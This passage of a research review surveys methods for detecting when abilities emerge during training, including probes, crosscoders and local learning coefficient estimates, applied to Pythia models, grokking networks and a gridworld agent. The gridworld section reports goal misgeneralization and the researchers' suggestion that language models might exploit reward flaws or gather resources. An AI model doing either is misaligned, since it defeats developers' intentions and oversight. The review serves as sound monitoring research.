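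Another worry was that the probe could be trained on "dog" and tested on "Dog". When He and colleagues kept such variants in the same split, final accuracy fell to 84 per cent and one category never became readable, but the median step at which categories became readable didn't change. In a model with a billion parameters, the median was step 512, though this test didn't include the frequency and shuffling controls.

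These probes read the model's parameters, not its activations, so they show that similar words have similar rows but not that the model tracks anything about a particular text.

A study by He and colleagues used sentence openings such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are" rather than "is". At step 512, a probe on the activations of Pythia-6.9B could tell singular from plural subjects 93 per cent of the time, but the model preferred the right verb only 50 per cent of the time. The activations already separated the two cases, but along a direction that didn't yet match the difference between the unembedding rows for "are" and "is". By step 2,000, both figures were 100 per cent.

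The probe succeeded before the model's behaviour improved, but the lead was short and uncertain. The model's choices had improved by step 1,000, the next checkpoint, so the lead may be anything from a few steps to several hundred. The lead also depends on the training setup. He and colleagues changed only the learning rate of the output rows in small models with 31 million parameters. In a similar test, the gap between probe and output closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and by step 2,048 at a quarter of that rate, while the final loss barely differed. They trained each model only once.

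Other tests show how such a signal can mislead:

- **No lead.** When the task was to choose between "herself" and "himself", the probe and the model's own choices improved at about the same time.
- **Information without behaviour.** In sentences such as "The author that admires the senators likes", the probe was right every time at the end of training and the model only 75 per cent of the time. An alarm based on the probe would have overstated what the model could do.
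- **A high score at the start.** In sentences about one person giving an object to another, a probe could identify the recipient 93 per cent of the time in a model with random parameters. Its later success is therefore weak evidence of learning.

### Features that form during pretraining

Unlike a probe, a crosscoder needs no labels. It is a kind of sparse autoencoder fitted to many checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. The method approximates the activations at checkpoint θ as

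a^θ(x) ≈ f₁(x)d₁^θ + f₂(x)d₂^θ + … + b^θ.

Here fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i activates on the input x, and it is the same at every checkpoint. The direction dᵢ^θ can change between checkpoints, and its length is close to zero where the feature is absent. Plotting that length over training shows when the feature forms. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also uses this length to separate features specific to particular checkpoints from features shared by several.

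Ge and colleagues found that some features exist in the randomly initialized network and later fade. Most of the rest begin to form around training step 1,000 and reach full strength at very different times. Some appear abruptly and others gradually.

More complex features tend to peak later, but the correlation is only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appear at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which respond to the repeated token, mostly appear between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order matches the two steps of the copying circuit, so previous-token features might be an early sign of copying. But the gap is too wide to predict when copying would follow, and even small Pythia models learn simple repetition early. Many of the later features may refine an ability the model already has.

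Most features also change direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up almost perpendicular to their earlier directions. A probe fitted before that point could fail afterwards even if the model still represents the same thing, and a direction taken from the finished model would be useless for searching the earliest checkpoints. Anyone monitoring a run therefore needs to refit the probes during training.

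Crosscoders have a similar weakness as an early-warning method. Ge and colleagues fitted theirs to the whole run, including checkpoints from long after the features had formed. The choice of checkpoints can also change the result. In work by He and colleagues on the output rows of a Pythia model with a billion parameters, 24 per cent of the crosscoder features peaked early and then faded. The share was only 0.02 per cent when they left out the checkpoints before step 256.

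### A predictable order of skills

Even if the timing of an ability is partly random, the order in which abilities appear may be predictable. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested this with 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string or turning "run" into "running", and 38 tasks that combine them, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They evaluated models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints each.

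A model counted as having learned a skill at the first checkpoint where it reached at least 80 per cent accuracy on that skill. The rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the skills averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs of models, and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models learned copying first, followed by changes of case, changes of word form and translation. They learned multi-step arithmetic late.

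The agreement depends on the threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a skill as learned once a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They argue that a weak model can reach half of a poor best score without having learned the task, which is a fair objection to relative thresholds. But fixed thresholds may inflate the correlation, because all the skills a model never learned tie for last place, so two models that fail at the same hard tasks will seem to learn skills in a similar order.

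Combined tasks appeared no earlier than either of their parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in 3. A developer who ruled out a complex ability because a simpler one was missing would therefore sometimes be wrong.

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would develop without using that task's own scores. They averaged a model's activations over prompts that it answered correctly, which gave one vector per task, and measured how close these vectors were. The predicted accuracy at step t is then a weighted sum of the other tasks' accuracies at the same step:

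predicted accuracy(t) = w₁a₁(t) + w₂a₂(t) + …

The weights depend on how close the vectors are and stay the same throughout training. Across nine models, the average R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 and the average error from 7 to 20 percentage points. For translating French into English capitals, one model's predicted curve was off by less than 2 points on average.

R² can overstate accuracy here because it is a squared correlation, which doesn't fall when predictions are consistently too high or too low. When Liu and colleagues used only the simple tasks to predict the combined ones, R² for the smallest Pythia model rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.72, while the average prediction error grew from 20 to 30 points. Across all models, the error grew by an average of 13.5 points. The good predictions therefore depend heavily on other combined tasks.

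The method also doesn't predict later accuracy. It estimates a task's accuracy at step 50,000 from other tasks' scores at the same step, and it needs prompts the model has already answered correctly to compute the task's vector. The stable order in which skills appear is more useful for early warning, because a developer who sees a model learn word forms and translation can start testing for multi-step arithmetic. But with checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart, the order can't show how soon that skill will appear.

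## The local learning coefficient as a detector of stages

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes the shape of the loss surface around a checkpoint. Anyone with the network's parameters and some training data can estimate it without knowing what the network is learning, so it does not require a separate test for each skill. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues used the LLC to divide the training of two small transformers into stages, most of which matched changes in what the networks could do.

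### The volume of nearby solutions

A trained network usually has many neighbours, meaning slightly different parameter settings with almost the same loss. The LLC describes how fast this set shrinks as we demand a loss closer to the minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest loss in the neighbourhood. For small ε, in the simplest case,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

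where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC. (In some cases the right-hand side also includes a power of log(1/ε).)

Suppose a network has a single parameter w and its loss is w². The loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The volume is the length of that interval, 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4.

| Loss threshold ε | Length for w² | Length for w⁴ |
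|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Each hundredfold cut in the threshold shrinks the interval tenfold for w² but only about threefold for w⁴. Mathematicians call the minimum of w⁴ more degenerate.

When the loss is a sum of such terms, their contributions to the LLC add up. A parameter with a squared term contributes 1/2, one with a fourth-power term contributes 1/4, and an unused parameter contributes 0, so w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has an LLC of 1. Twice the LLC is therefore a kind of effective parameter count. Two parameters can also count as one. The loss (u + v)² depends only on the sum of u and v, so its LLC is 1/2, the same as for a single parameter with a squared term.

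The LLC does not depend on how steep the valley is. For a loss of 100w², the interval where the loss stays below a given threshold is a tenth as long as for w², but it shrinks at the same rate as the threshold falls, so the LLC is still 1/2. Hoogland and colleagues therefore warn against picturing a low LLC as a broad valley.

### How a more complex solution takes over

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, gives a reason to expect the LLC to matter for learning. In the Bayesian posterior given n examples, the probability of a region of parameter settings is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy:

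F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

L is the average loss per example at the best point in the region. The term nL favours accuracy, and λ ln n favours simplicity. Accuracy matters more as n grows, because n grows faster than ln n.

Suppose solution B's loss is 0.01 lower than solution A's, but its LLC is 5 higher. B becomes more probable once 0.01n exceeds 5 ln n, which happens at about n = 4,170 examples.

| Examples | B's gain from lower loss | B's penalty for higher LLC | Odds |
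|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | 45 billion to 1 for A |
| 3,640 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 100 to 1 for A |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | even |
| 4,690 | 46.9 | 42.3 | 100 to 1 for B |

The odds shift from 100 to 1 for A to 100 to 1 for B while the number of examples grows by less than a third, even though neither solution changes. The calculation leaves out smaller terms, such as each region's prior probability, which would move the crossing point.

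Gradient descent need not follow this pattern. In the formula, n is the number of examples rather than training steps. Grokking happens while a network trains on a fixed set of examples, so n stays constant and the formula doesn't predict a switch at any particular step. The posterior also compares all regions at once, whereas a network in training is at one point and has to move to a better one. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, therefore use the LLC only to rank solutions and treat the timing as a matter of training dynamics. Gradient descent with random batches can sometimes resemble sampling from a posterior, but they regard a full theoretical connection as an open problem.

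### Estimating the LLC by sampling

It is impossible to measure V(ε) directly for a network with millions of parameters. The usual estimator starts at a checkpoint w*, lets the parameters drift at random among nearby low-loss settings, and compares the average loss along the way with the loss at the start:

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at w*).

Each step of the walk combines a small move downhill on a batch of data, a pull back towards w*, and random noise. nβ sets how strongly the walk is biased towards low loss. If the minimum is very degenerate, the walk can visit many low-loss settings, so the average loss rises little.

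The one-parameter examples show why this works. With a loss of w² and no pull, the walk visits each setting with probability proportional to e^(−nβw²). The average loss is then 1/(2nβ), and multiplying it by nβ gives 1/2. For a loss of w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4.

For their two-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 walks of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with batches of 100 texts. This took about 200 hours on a single A100 GPU. For the other transformer, they ran 10 walks of 5,000 steps and discarded the first 1,000 steps of each, which took up to 72 processor-hours. They chose the settings by trial and error at the final checkpoint, then checked them at some earlier ones. The estimate diverges if the steps are too large and never settles if they are too small. If the pull is too weak, the walk moves away to a better solution.

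The theory applies only at a local minimum, and a network that is still improving is not at one. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training with a strong enough pull, but they say nobody has explained why the method works away from a minimum.

In some simple networks, the LLC can be calculated exactly and used to check the estimator. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a bottleneck of r units, for which the LLC should be 100r − 0.5r². A curve fitted to the estimates had the terms 87.3r − 0.43r², with coefficients about 13 and 14 per cent too small. A constant error of that size would not matter much for finding stages, which are identified from the shape of the LLC curve over training.

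In *Symmetries and Singularities*, Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) derived the exact LLC for another case, the two matrices that determine which positions an attention head attends to. If each matrix has d rows and k columns, the attention pattern depends only on their product, so k² directions in parameter space have no effect. When the product the head has to learn has rank k, the LLC is (2dk − k²)/2. With 256 rows and 32 columns, this gives 7,680, compared with 8,192 (half the number of parameters) if every direction had an effect.

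### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues studied an attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They looked for plateaus in its LLC curve, where the LLC briefly stops rising or falling, and used these as the boundaries between stages. They then searched for changes in the model that matched each stage.

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predicts the next token from the current one alone |
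| 900 to 6,500 | Uses word position and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Attention to the previous token strengthens in two heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model makes better use of earlier text |
| From 17,000 | No significant change found |

Around step 900, the model's predictions came closest to a simple table of which tokens follow which. Until then, removing all information about position had made almost no difference. In the third and fourth stages, the model acquired the two-step copying circuit described in the section on pretraining. By the end of the fourth stage, it was much better at completing the name "Dursley" when the name had appeared earlier in the text.

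The other transformer has about 50,000 parameters and solves small regression problems. Each prompt gives pairs of inputs and outputs calculated from a hidden list of coefficients, with some noise. The network must predict the output for a new input. For the first 1,000 steps it learned to answer close to zero whatever the prompt, which is the best guess without any examples. From step 1,000 to 40,000 it learned to use the examples. In the next two stages, up to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and many weights in its last normalization layer fell to zero. The LLC dropped steeply over these two stages, and Hoogland and colleagues suspect that the zeroed weights explain part of the drop. They found no significant change in the fifth stage.

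The match between stages and abilities is fairly good evidence that the LLC tracks real changes. However, the researchers looked for those changes after finding the stage boundaries, and with enough measures some were bound to fit. The copying circuit is the strongest case because other researchers had already identified it and defined ways to measure it. The stages were also repeatable. The first four appeared in all five runs of the language model with different seeds, though the last stage split further in three of them. The regression network showed the same five stages in all five of its runs.

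Hoogland and colleagues also compared the LLC with two standard measures of curvature, both based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the regression network, these measures revealed only one of the four boundaries between stages. Around step 20,000, the curvature began to fall while the LLC was still rising. However, two of the four boundaries were clearly visible in the ordinary loss curve, so the LLC's advantage over that curve was that it revealed the other two.

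### Did the LLC move before behaviour?

The published method can date stages only after they have happened. Hoogland and colleagues first smoothed the whole LLC curve, so the smoothed value at step 6,500 also depends on later checkpoints. They then calculated the curve's slope against the logarithm of the training step and looked for points where the slope was at or near zero. Someone watching a live run could not tell a plateau from a lasting halt until the curve started to change again.

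The boundaries also depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance for a near-zero slope and the choice of time axis. A peak has zero slope on any time axis, but a slowdown may count as a plateau on a logarithmic axis and not on a linear one.

The best candidate for an early signal is the LLC's fall between steps 6,500 and 8,500, which began roughly 2,000 steps before the stage in which the language model became better at using earlier text. But previous-token attention, half of the copying circuit, was strengthening during those same steps. A measure made for this circuit would have responded even sooner, because the circuit's heads had begun to work together before step 6,500, when neither the model's outputs nor its attention patterns had measurably changed. An observer also could not have predicted from the falling LLC that the model would learn to copy.

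The other boundaries give no clear warning. The boundary at step 900 came when the language model had just learned which tokens follow which. In the regression network, the answers were closest to zero slightly after the first boundary, so the LLC gave very little advance warning.

The earliest evidence came from the toy superposition model of Chen, Lau and colleagues, a tiny network that must represent many features in a few dimensions. Its weights form shapes that grow more complex during training, for example from a triangle to a square. Hoogland and colleagues report that the estimated LLC changed suddenly at these transitions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that the LLC of an agent's policy in a small gridworld also rose rapidly at each transition.

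Researchers working on this approach reported that, in their limited experience, measures like the local learning coefficient reveal an ongoing transition sooner than training or test performance does, for example in toy models of superposition. They did not know whether this was early enough to catch a new structure as it starts to form.

### The LLC during grokking

Grokking is a natural test of whether the local learning coefficient (LLC) can detect stages. If the solution that generalizes has a lower LLC than the memorized one, the LLC should fall as the network switches between them, while the training loss stays near zero.

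The clearest case of the LLC changing before generalization comes from Cullen and colleagues, who trained networks on addition modulo 53 in 100 runs. Each network had one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. On average, the LLC rose to a peak before the network generalized, then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs climbed.

Its value as a warning is doubtful, though. Cullen and colleagues note that the LLC closely mirrored the validation loss, the loss on unseen pairs, which takes far less computation. A simple estimate of total curvature also peaked before generalization and followed the LLC until the end of grokking, unlike in the regression transformer. After that, the LLC kept falling while the curvature rose. The LLC requires only training data, which is a practical advantage over the validation loss. But an observer can recognize a peak only once the curve has started to fall,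 and an average over 100 runs does not show how far ahead of generalization the peak came in each run.

The theory in the same study does not explain the fall. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for the LLC of quadratic networks. For the network they trained, which had 1,024 hidden units, these give

- between ½ × 53 × 105 ≈ 2,783 and ½ × 53 × 1,024 = 27,136 for a memorizing solution
- ½ × 1,024 × (3 × 53 − 1) = 80,896 for a typical generalizing solution.

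This order is the reverse of what is expected, since the generalizing solution should have the lower value. The two results are not really comparable, because the formula for the memorizing solution treats the hidden layer as frozen and leaves out its parameters. Cullen and colleagues also warn that a trained network may have a lower LLC than the typical value. The evidence that the LLC falls therefore comes from the measured curve. The experiments did support another prediction, that the final LLC grows in proportion to the number of hidden units.

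Lakkapragada asked whether the LLC could explain how long grokking takes. The idea came from chemistry, where the speed of a reaction depends exponentially on an energy barrier. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Lakkapragada estimated the LLC of those 168 before and after grokking, calculated the change in free energy, and plotted it against the logarithm of the time to grok. The points followed a consistent downward slope, but the fit was poor.

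Lakkapragada considers the slope consistent with the hypothesis, although the formula as printed implies an upward slope. The comparison with chemistry is also loose, because a reaction's speed depends on the height of the barrier, while this experiment measured only the difference between start and end. A repeat on 60 toy superposition models was inconclusive, since the slope changed direction depending on the method used to detect transitions. Lakkapragada estimated the LLC only for networks that grokked, although the 332 that never did would have been useful for measuring false alarms.

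### Which examples matter during a transition

A change in the LLC doesn't show what the network is learning. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith et al., 2025) addresses this by measuring the influence of one example on another. It uses the same kind of random walk around a checkpoint, but records the loss on individual examples. If the losses on two examples rise and fall together during the walk, giving more weight to one in training should also lower the loss on the other. The influence is the covariance of the two losses, with the sign reversed.

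The theory predicts that influence can peak at a transition. Suppose the posterior is split between an old solution with probability π and a new one with probability 1 − π. The split adds

π(1 − π) × (difference in loss on example 1) × (difference in loss on example 2)

to the covariance, where each difference is between the old and the new solution. The factor π(1 − π) is largest at an even split, where it equals 0.25. At odds of 100 to 1 it is only about 0.01, or 4 per cent of its peak. In the worked example of solutions A and B, this signal would therefore be very weak until about 3,640 of the 4,170 examples had come in. The extra term is largest for the examples on which the old and new solutions disagree most, so it also points to the data behind the change.

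Lee and colleagues tested this on one of the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues had solved. The network learns the features of living things, first distinguishing animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Early in training, the example "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow", because both are animals. Later, it hindered learning "sparrow", because the network had to separate mammals from birds. Influence peaked when the network began to learn each new distinction. Removing an example only during its peak did more damage than removing it at other times, which is good causal evidence that the peaks mark when an example matters.

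Lee and colleagues also report that the influence of individual tokens in language models changes suddenly at known stages. In both settings, the measure detects a transition while it happens.

### Noise and the choice of reference point

The shape of an LLC curve can depend on the estimator. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, compared several estimators on five small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. Some subtract a reference loss from the average loss during the walk, as Hoogland and colleagues do. Others need no reference loss because they use the variance of the loss, multiplied by (nβ)². For the loss w², this also gives 1/2.

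| Epoch | Average loss minus loss at the checkpoint | Average loss minus lowest loss on the walk | Variance | Variance, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 559 | 228 |

All the figures describe the same networks and have the same scaling, yet some curves rise where others fall. The usual estimator, in the second column, starts far below zero, which is impossible for a true LLC. The estimate is negative because the network is still on a slope early in training, so the walk moves downhill to a lower loss.

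Each loss is computed on a random batch of images, so it varies even when the parameters stay the same. The last column corrects for this variation, which Cai measured by evaluating the same parameters on several batches and then subtracted. At epoch 40, it made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance. From epoch 40 to epoch 100, the variance fell in all five networks without the correction but rose in all five with it.

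The 77.5 per cent figure does not apply to Hoogland and colleagues' results, because random errors largely cancel in an average but always add to a variance. The dependence on a reference point does affect their method, particularly early in training. Cai's curves also changed with the distance the walk could move from the checkpoint, although the corrected curve fell early and rose late in 19 of 20 combinations of network and distance. It is not yet known whether this change from falling to rising marks any change in what a network can do.

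### Measurements on larger models

The largest models with published LLC estimates have 6.9 billion parameters. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated the LLC of Pythia models of various sizes at checkpoints throughout training. As an independent check, the researchers rounded every parameter to one of a limited number of values and measured how coarse the rounding could be before the loss rose by 0.5. A more complex solution should require finer rounding. Over a wide range of checkpoints, the LLC and the required fineness rose together, and a straight line explained 98 per cent of the variation.

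This is evidence that the estimates reflect something real, but Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of the fits and did not look for stages. They say the method's main limitations are its sensitivity to settings and a probable gap between estimated and true values.

Related methods use the same kind of random walk to measure how a model's components respond to changes in the data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applied one of these methods to a 9-billion-parameter model that scores other models' answers. These methods require considerable computation. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used up to 40 H200 GPUs at once for up to five days per run, or at most 4,800 GPU-hours, on Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Monitoring a training run would mean repeating such measurements at many checkpoints.

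It is also unclear whether estimates at this scale describe the immediate surroundings of a checkpoint. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, examined all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B on a nested bracket-matching task. They found that with standard settings, the walk moved each parameter by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull.

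Ji and colleagues therefore sampled only within a region where the predictions stayed almost the same. When they displaced the parameters by about 2.5 per cent of their typical size, ordinary curvature predicted the average rise in loss with a median error of 0.04 per cent. The difference between w² and w⁴, which is the reason to prefer the LLC to curvature, hardly mattered there.

They then compared this local geometry with a circuit for matching brackets, which they had identified separately through causal interventions. For each of the model's 144 attention heads and neuron layers, they measured how much the predictions depended on it and how steeply the loss rose around its parameters. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the two measures had a median correlation of 0.51. When they replaced each component's change in dependence with the typical change across the whole model, the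 correlation was still 0.50. Most of the match therefore came from a trend shared by all components, which makes it weak evidence of where a circuit is forming. The correlation also gives no lead time, because it compares changes over the same interval.

To match brackets, a model has to track the most recent one still open. Changes in the estimate from the standard walk correlated at 0.46 with changes in how well a probe could recover the distance to that bracket. The local measures missed this relationship, even though the standard walk strays too far to measure the LLC properly. The correlation is the closest link so far between an LLC-style estimate and a hidden state inside a language model, but it comes from one model and one artificial task.

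## Agents trained by reward

A language model in pretraining learns from existing text, while an agent trained by reinforcement learning learns by acting. The agent receives a reward that depends on the result of its actions, and training makes rewarded actions more probable. Its rule for choosing actions is called a policy. When the policy changes, the agent meets different situations and so learns from different data, as AlphaZero did when it played against itself. We can see what happens to the LLC when one policy replaces another in a much simpler agent.

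### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, a neural network controls a mouse on an 11-by-11 grid and earns a reward when the mouse reaches a piece of cheese. A reward after T moves counts as γ^(T−1), where γ is slightly below 1, so shorter paths earn more. In some training episodes the cheese lies in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can lie anywhere. Corner episodes made up about a third of the total in the main runs of the paper's January 2026 version and 40 per cent in those of the November version.

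Training usually passes through three policies:

- **Coin toss:** the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
- **Corner:** the mouse takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, and goes through the cheese if it can do so on the way.
- **Cheese:** the mouse takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner and the mouse is on the top row, ten squares to the right. Under the coin-toss policy, half the mouse's moves push against the upper wall, so it needs 20 moves on average instead of 10. With γ = 0.98, that lowers the expected reward from 0.83 to 0.68. The corner policy avoids these wasted moves, but it misses any cheese below the mouse or to its right. Across all 14,520 combinations of positions, it reaches the cheese only 29 per cent of the time.

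The researchers measure performance by regret, which is the best possible expected reward minus the policy's expected reward. Regret stays roughly level while a policy lasts and drops quickly when the next one replaces it. The LLC, which here describes the geometry of the regret instead of the loss, rises quickly at the same points, and the researchers call the two curves "opposing staircases".

| Policy | Mean LLC, November version | Mean LLC, January version | Mean LLC, January version, corner episodes only |
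|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 28 | 31 | 45 |
| Corner | 126 | 107 | 103 |
| Cheese | 329 | 562 | 246 |

The order is the same in each column, but the figure for the cheese policy varies widely. The two versions used different proportions of corner episodes and different values of γ, so an LLC threshold from one set of runs might not work for another.

The LLC seems to carry information that regret does not. In the November version, the averages for the three policies do not lie on a straight line when plotted against regret (p = 0.0001 across 23 runs), though the relationship could still be curved. Better evidence comes from within the later policies, where the LLC typically declines while regret hardly changes, apparently because training finds simpler ways to produce the same behaviour. The overall size of the parameters rises steadily throughout, rather than in steps.

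### Whether the LLC moves first

The study does not measure a lead time between the LLC and regret. Its curves show the two changing together, but the checkpoints get further apart as training goes on, so a short lead in either direction could go unnoticed.

The timing of the change in behaviour is also uncertain. The researchers count a policy as present when the distance between the network's action probabilities and the policy's is less than 15 per cent of the maximum possible. Lowering this threshold to 8.5 per cent lengthens the measured gap between the coin-toss and corner policies by up to 43 per cent, and raising it above 16 per cent makes the corner policy appear too early. Any claim that an internal change precedes the change in behaviour would have to hold across different thresholds.

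Here too, estimating the LLC takes a lot of compute. Each estimate uses five random walks of 6,000 steps each, with 4,800 mazes per step, or 144 million mazes for one checkpoint. Regret can be computed exactly from the network's action probabilities.

The best forecast in the study involves no measurement of the network at all. The number of training steps that the change from coin toss to corner takes is roughly

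−180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ),

where α is the share of episodes in which the cheese can lie anywhere. With α = 0.6, this gives about 990 steps for γ = 0.98 and 1,740 for γ = 0.99. The formula explains 99.3 per cent of the variation and is never off by more than 9.1 per cent, though the researchers fitted it to the same runs. A developer could use such a formula only after training many similar agents.

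The theory behind the LLC does not predict the timing accurately either. In the November version, the cheese policy's LLC is 203 higher than the corner policy's, and the corner policy's regret works out to about 0.37 when γ = 0.98. A Bayesian learner should therefore switch to the cheese policy once 0.37n exceeds 203 ln n, where n is the number of episodes. This happens after about 4,600 episodes. But in the January version, some runs with other settings had not reached the cheese policy after 5 billion moves.

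### When two policies score alike

When the cheese is in the corner, the corner policy and the cheese policy both take a shortest path to it, so both have zero regret and their scores can't be used to tell them apart. The researchers therefore estimated the LLC using only these episodes, to see whether it would still reflect the change from one policy to the other.

In the January version, the mean LLC estimate rose from 103 to 246, but the spread of the second figure, 149, was larger than the rise. The January conclusion presented this as proof that the LLC can reveal changes that do not show in behaviour. The more careful November version leaves this claim out of its conclusion. An appendix reports that the change is often visible as a spike or a sudden change of slope, but that the estimates vary much more, both within and between runs, than those made on all training episodes.

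This is still the study's most interesting result for monitoring, because a developer of a large model can't test every situation. But the study gives no detection rate, only the word "frequently", and nobody has counted how often a similar spike appears when the policy stays the same. The signal also appears as the policy changes, so it gives no advance warning.

### A capable agent with the wrong goal

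The corner policy is a small example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The mouse moves efficiently and gets the cheese whenever it is in the corner, but if the cheese is to the mouse's lower right, the mouse walks away from it. If the cheese is in the corner in every training episode, the agent never needs to learn to do anything but go there. If some episodes put the cheese elsewhere, the agent learns to head for the corner first and for the cheese later, so a developer who stopped training too early would get an agent that still heads for the corner.

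*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* attributes this order to the corner policy's lower LLC, which favours that policy while data is scarce. The researchers suggest that the same preference for simplicity could lead language models to exploit flaws in their reward, or agents to gather resources as an all-purpose strategy. The gridworld experiments don't test either suggestion.

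An alarm set to fire when the LLC rises would have fired twice in a typical run. The agent acquired the wrong goal at the first rise and the intended one at the second. The level of the LLC therefore does not show whether a goal is good, and a plateau does not show that the agent has reached its final goal.

### A new policy without a new map

A change of policy is weak evidence that an agent has acquired a world model. The mouse's network receives the whole grid as input, so there is no hidden state to infer. The coin-toss policy doesn't require any information from the grid. The cheese policy requires only whether the cheese is above or below the mouse and whether it is to the left or right.

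Even finding these differences with a probe would prove little. The input marks the mouse and the cheese in separate channels, so the number of rows between them is a weighted sum of the input values and fails the "learned" condition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set. The second transition may be a change in how the network uses information that was in the input all along.

Agents that cannot see their surroundings provide a better test. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach given coordinates in digital copies of real houses. The agents sensed only their own movement. They had a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next, and nothing in its design favoured a map.

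In unfamiliar houses the agents reached the target 95.1 per cent of the time, mostly by following walls. Their paths were fairly inefficient, scoring 62.9 on a scale where 100 means always succeeding by the shortest route. A standard wall-following program scored 46, even though it was given the better direction to turn at each obstacle.

Wijmans and colleagues tested what the memory held by transplanting it. One blind agent walked from the start to the target, and a second then began the same journey with the first agent's final memory. The second agent cut out detours and scored 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the first. Second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one produced by an untrained network, scored about 13 points lower than those given the transplanted memory, which therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement. The transplanted memory helped just as much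 on the way back from the target to the start, which a stored list of turns would not readily explain.

The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. They scored each plan by dividing the area shared by the drawn and true free space by the total area the two cover. The average score was 32.5 per cent with a trained agent's memory and 12.5 per cent with an untrained agent's. If the drawn and true free space each cover 100 squares, a score of 32.5 per cent means they share about 49. Some of the detail comes from the drawing network, which has learned that one wall of a corridor usually implies another.

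The transplant is the stronger result by the standard of correspondence and use, because it changed what an agent did. The map also depends on the task. The agents forgot detours that had not helped them reach the target. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of floor plans in the memories of agents with a depth camera, perhaps because an agent that can see the walls has less need to remember them.

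*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025) studies agents that see only the 3-by-3 squares around them in a 10-by-10 maze. After reaching the goal, an agent returns to the start but keeps its memory, so its next attempt can use what it has learned. In 10,000 new mazes, the agents reached the goal 96 per cent of the time, and the routes they took on their last attempts were close to the shortest path.

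Li and Liu turned each path into a small greyscale image and looked for combinations of memory values that correlated with combinations of pixels. The ten best matches each had a correlation above 0.8. Disturbing the memory along those dimensions doubled path length and halved the success rate, so the agents rely on them. But the images show the agent's path and not the walls, so the memory could match them by encoding the chosen route, without a map of the maze. The method also selects for high correlations, so the figures mean little without a baseline from mismatched paths and memories.

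Neither study's main evidence shows how quickly the ability to make maps developed. Wijmans and colleagues compared trained agents only with untrained ones. Li and Liu report that performance had improved greatly after about 8,000 generations of training, but they analyzed the memory of trained agents. AlphaZero remains the best example of a reward-trained network whose internal concepts researchers followed through training.

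A blind agent forms its map of a particular house only after training, as it explores, just as language models form beliefs while reading a prompt. The agent's success improves the further back its memory can reach, up to about 1,000 steps.

### Jumps in learning to reason

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning in language models. The model writes out solutions to problems with checkable answers, and training reinforces the solutions that reach the correct answer. Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *How LLMs Learn to Reason* that the model learns individual problems in sudden jumps, even though the average reward changes smoothly. A smooth loss curve in pretraining can hide jumps in the same way, because it averages over many separate skills.

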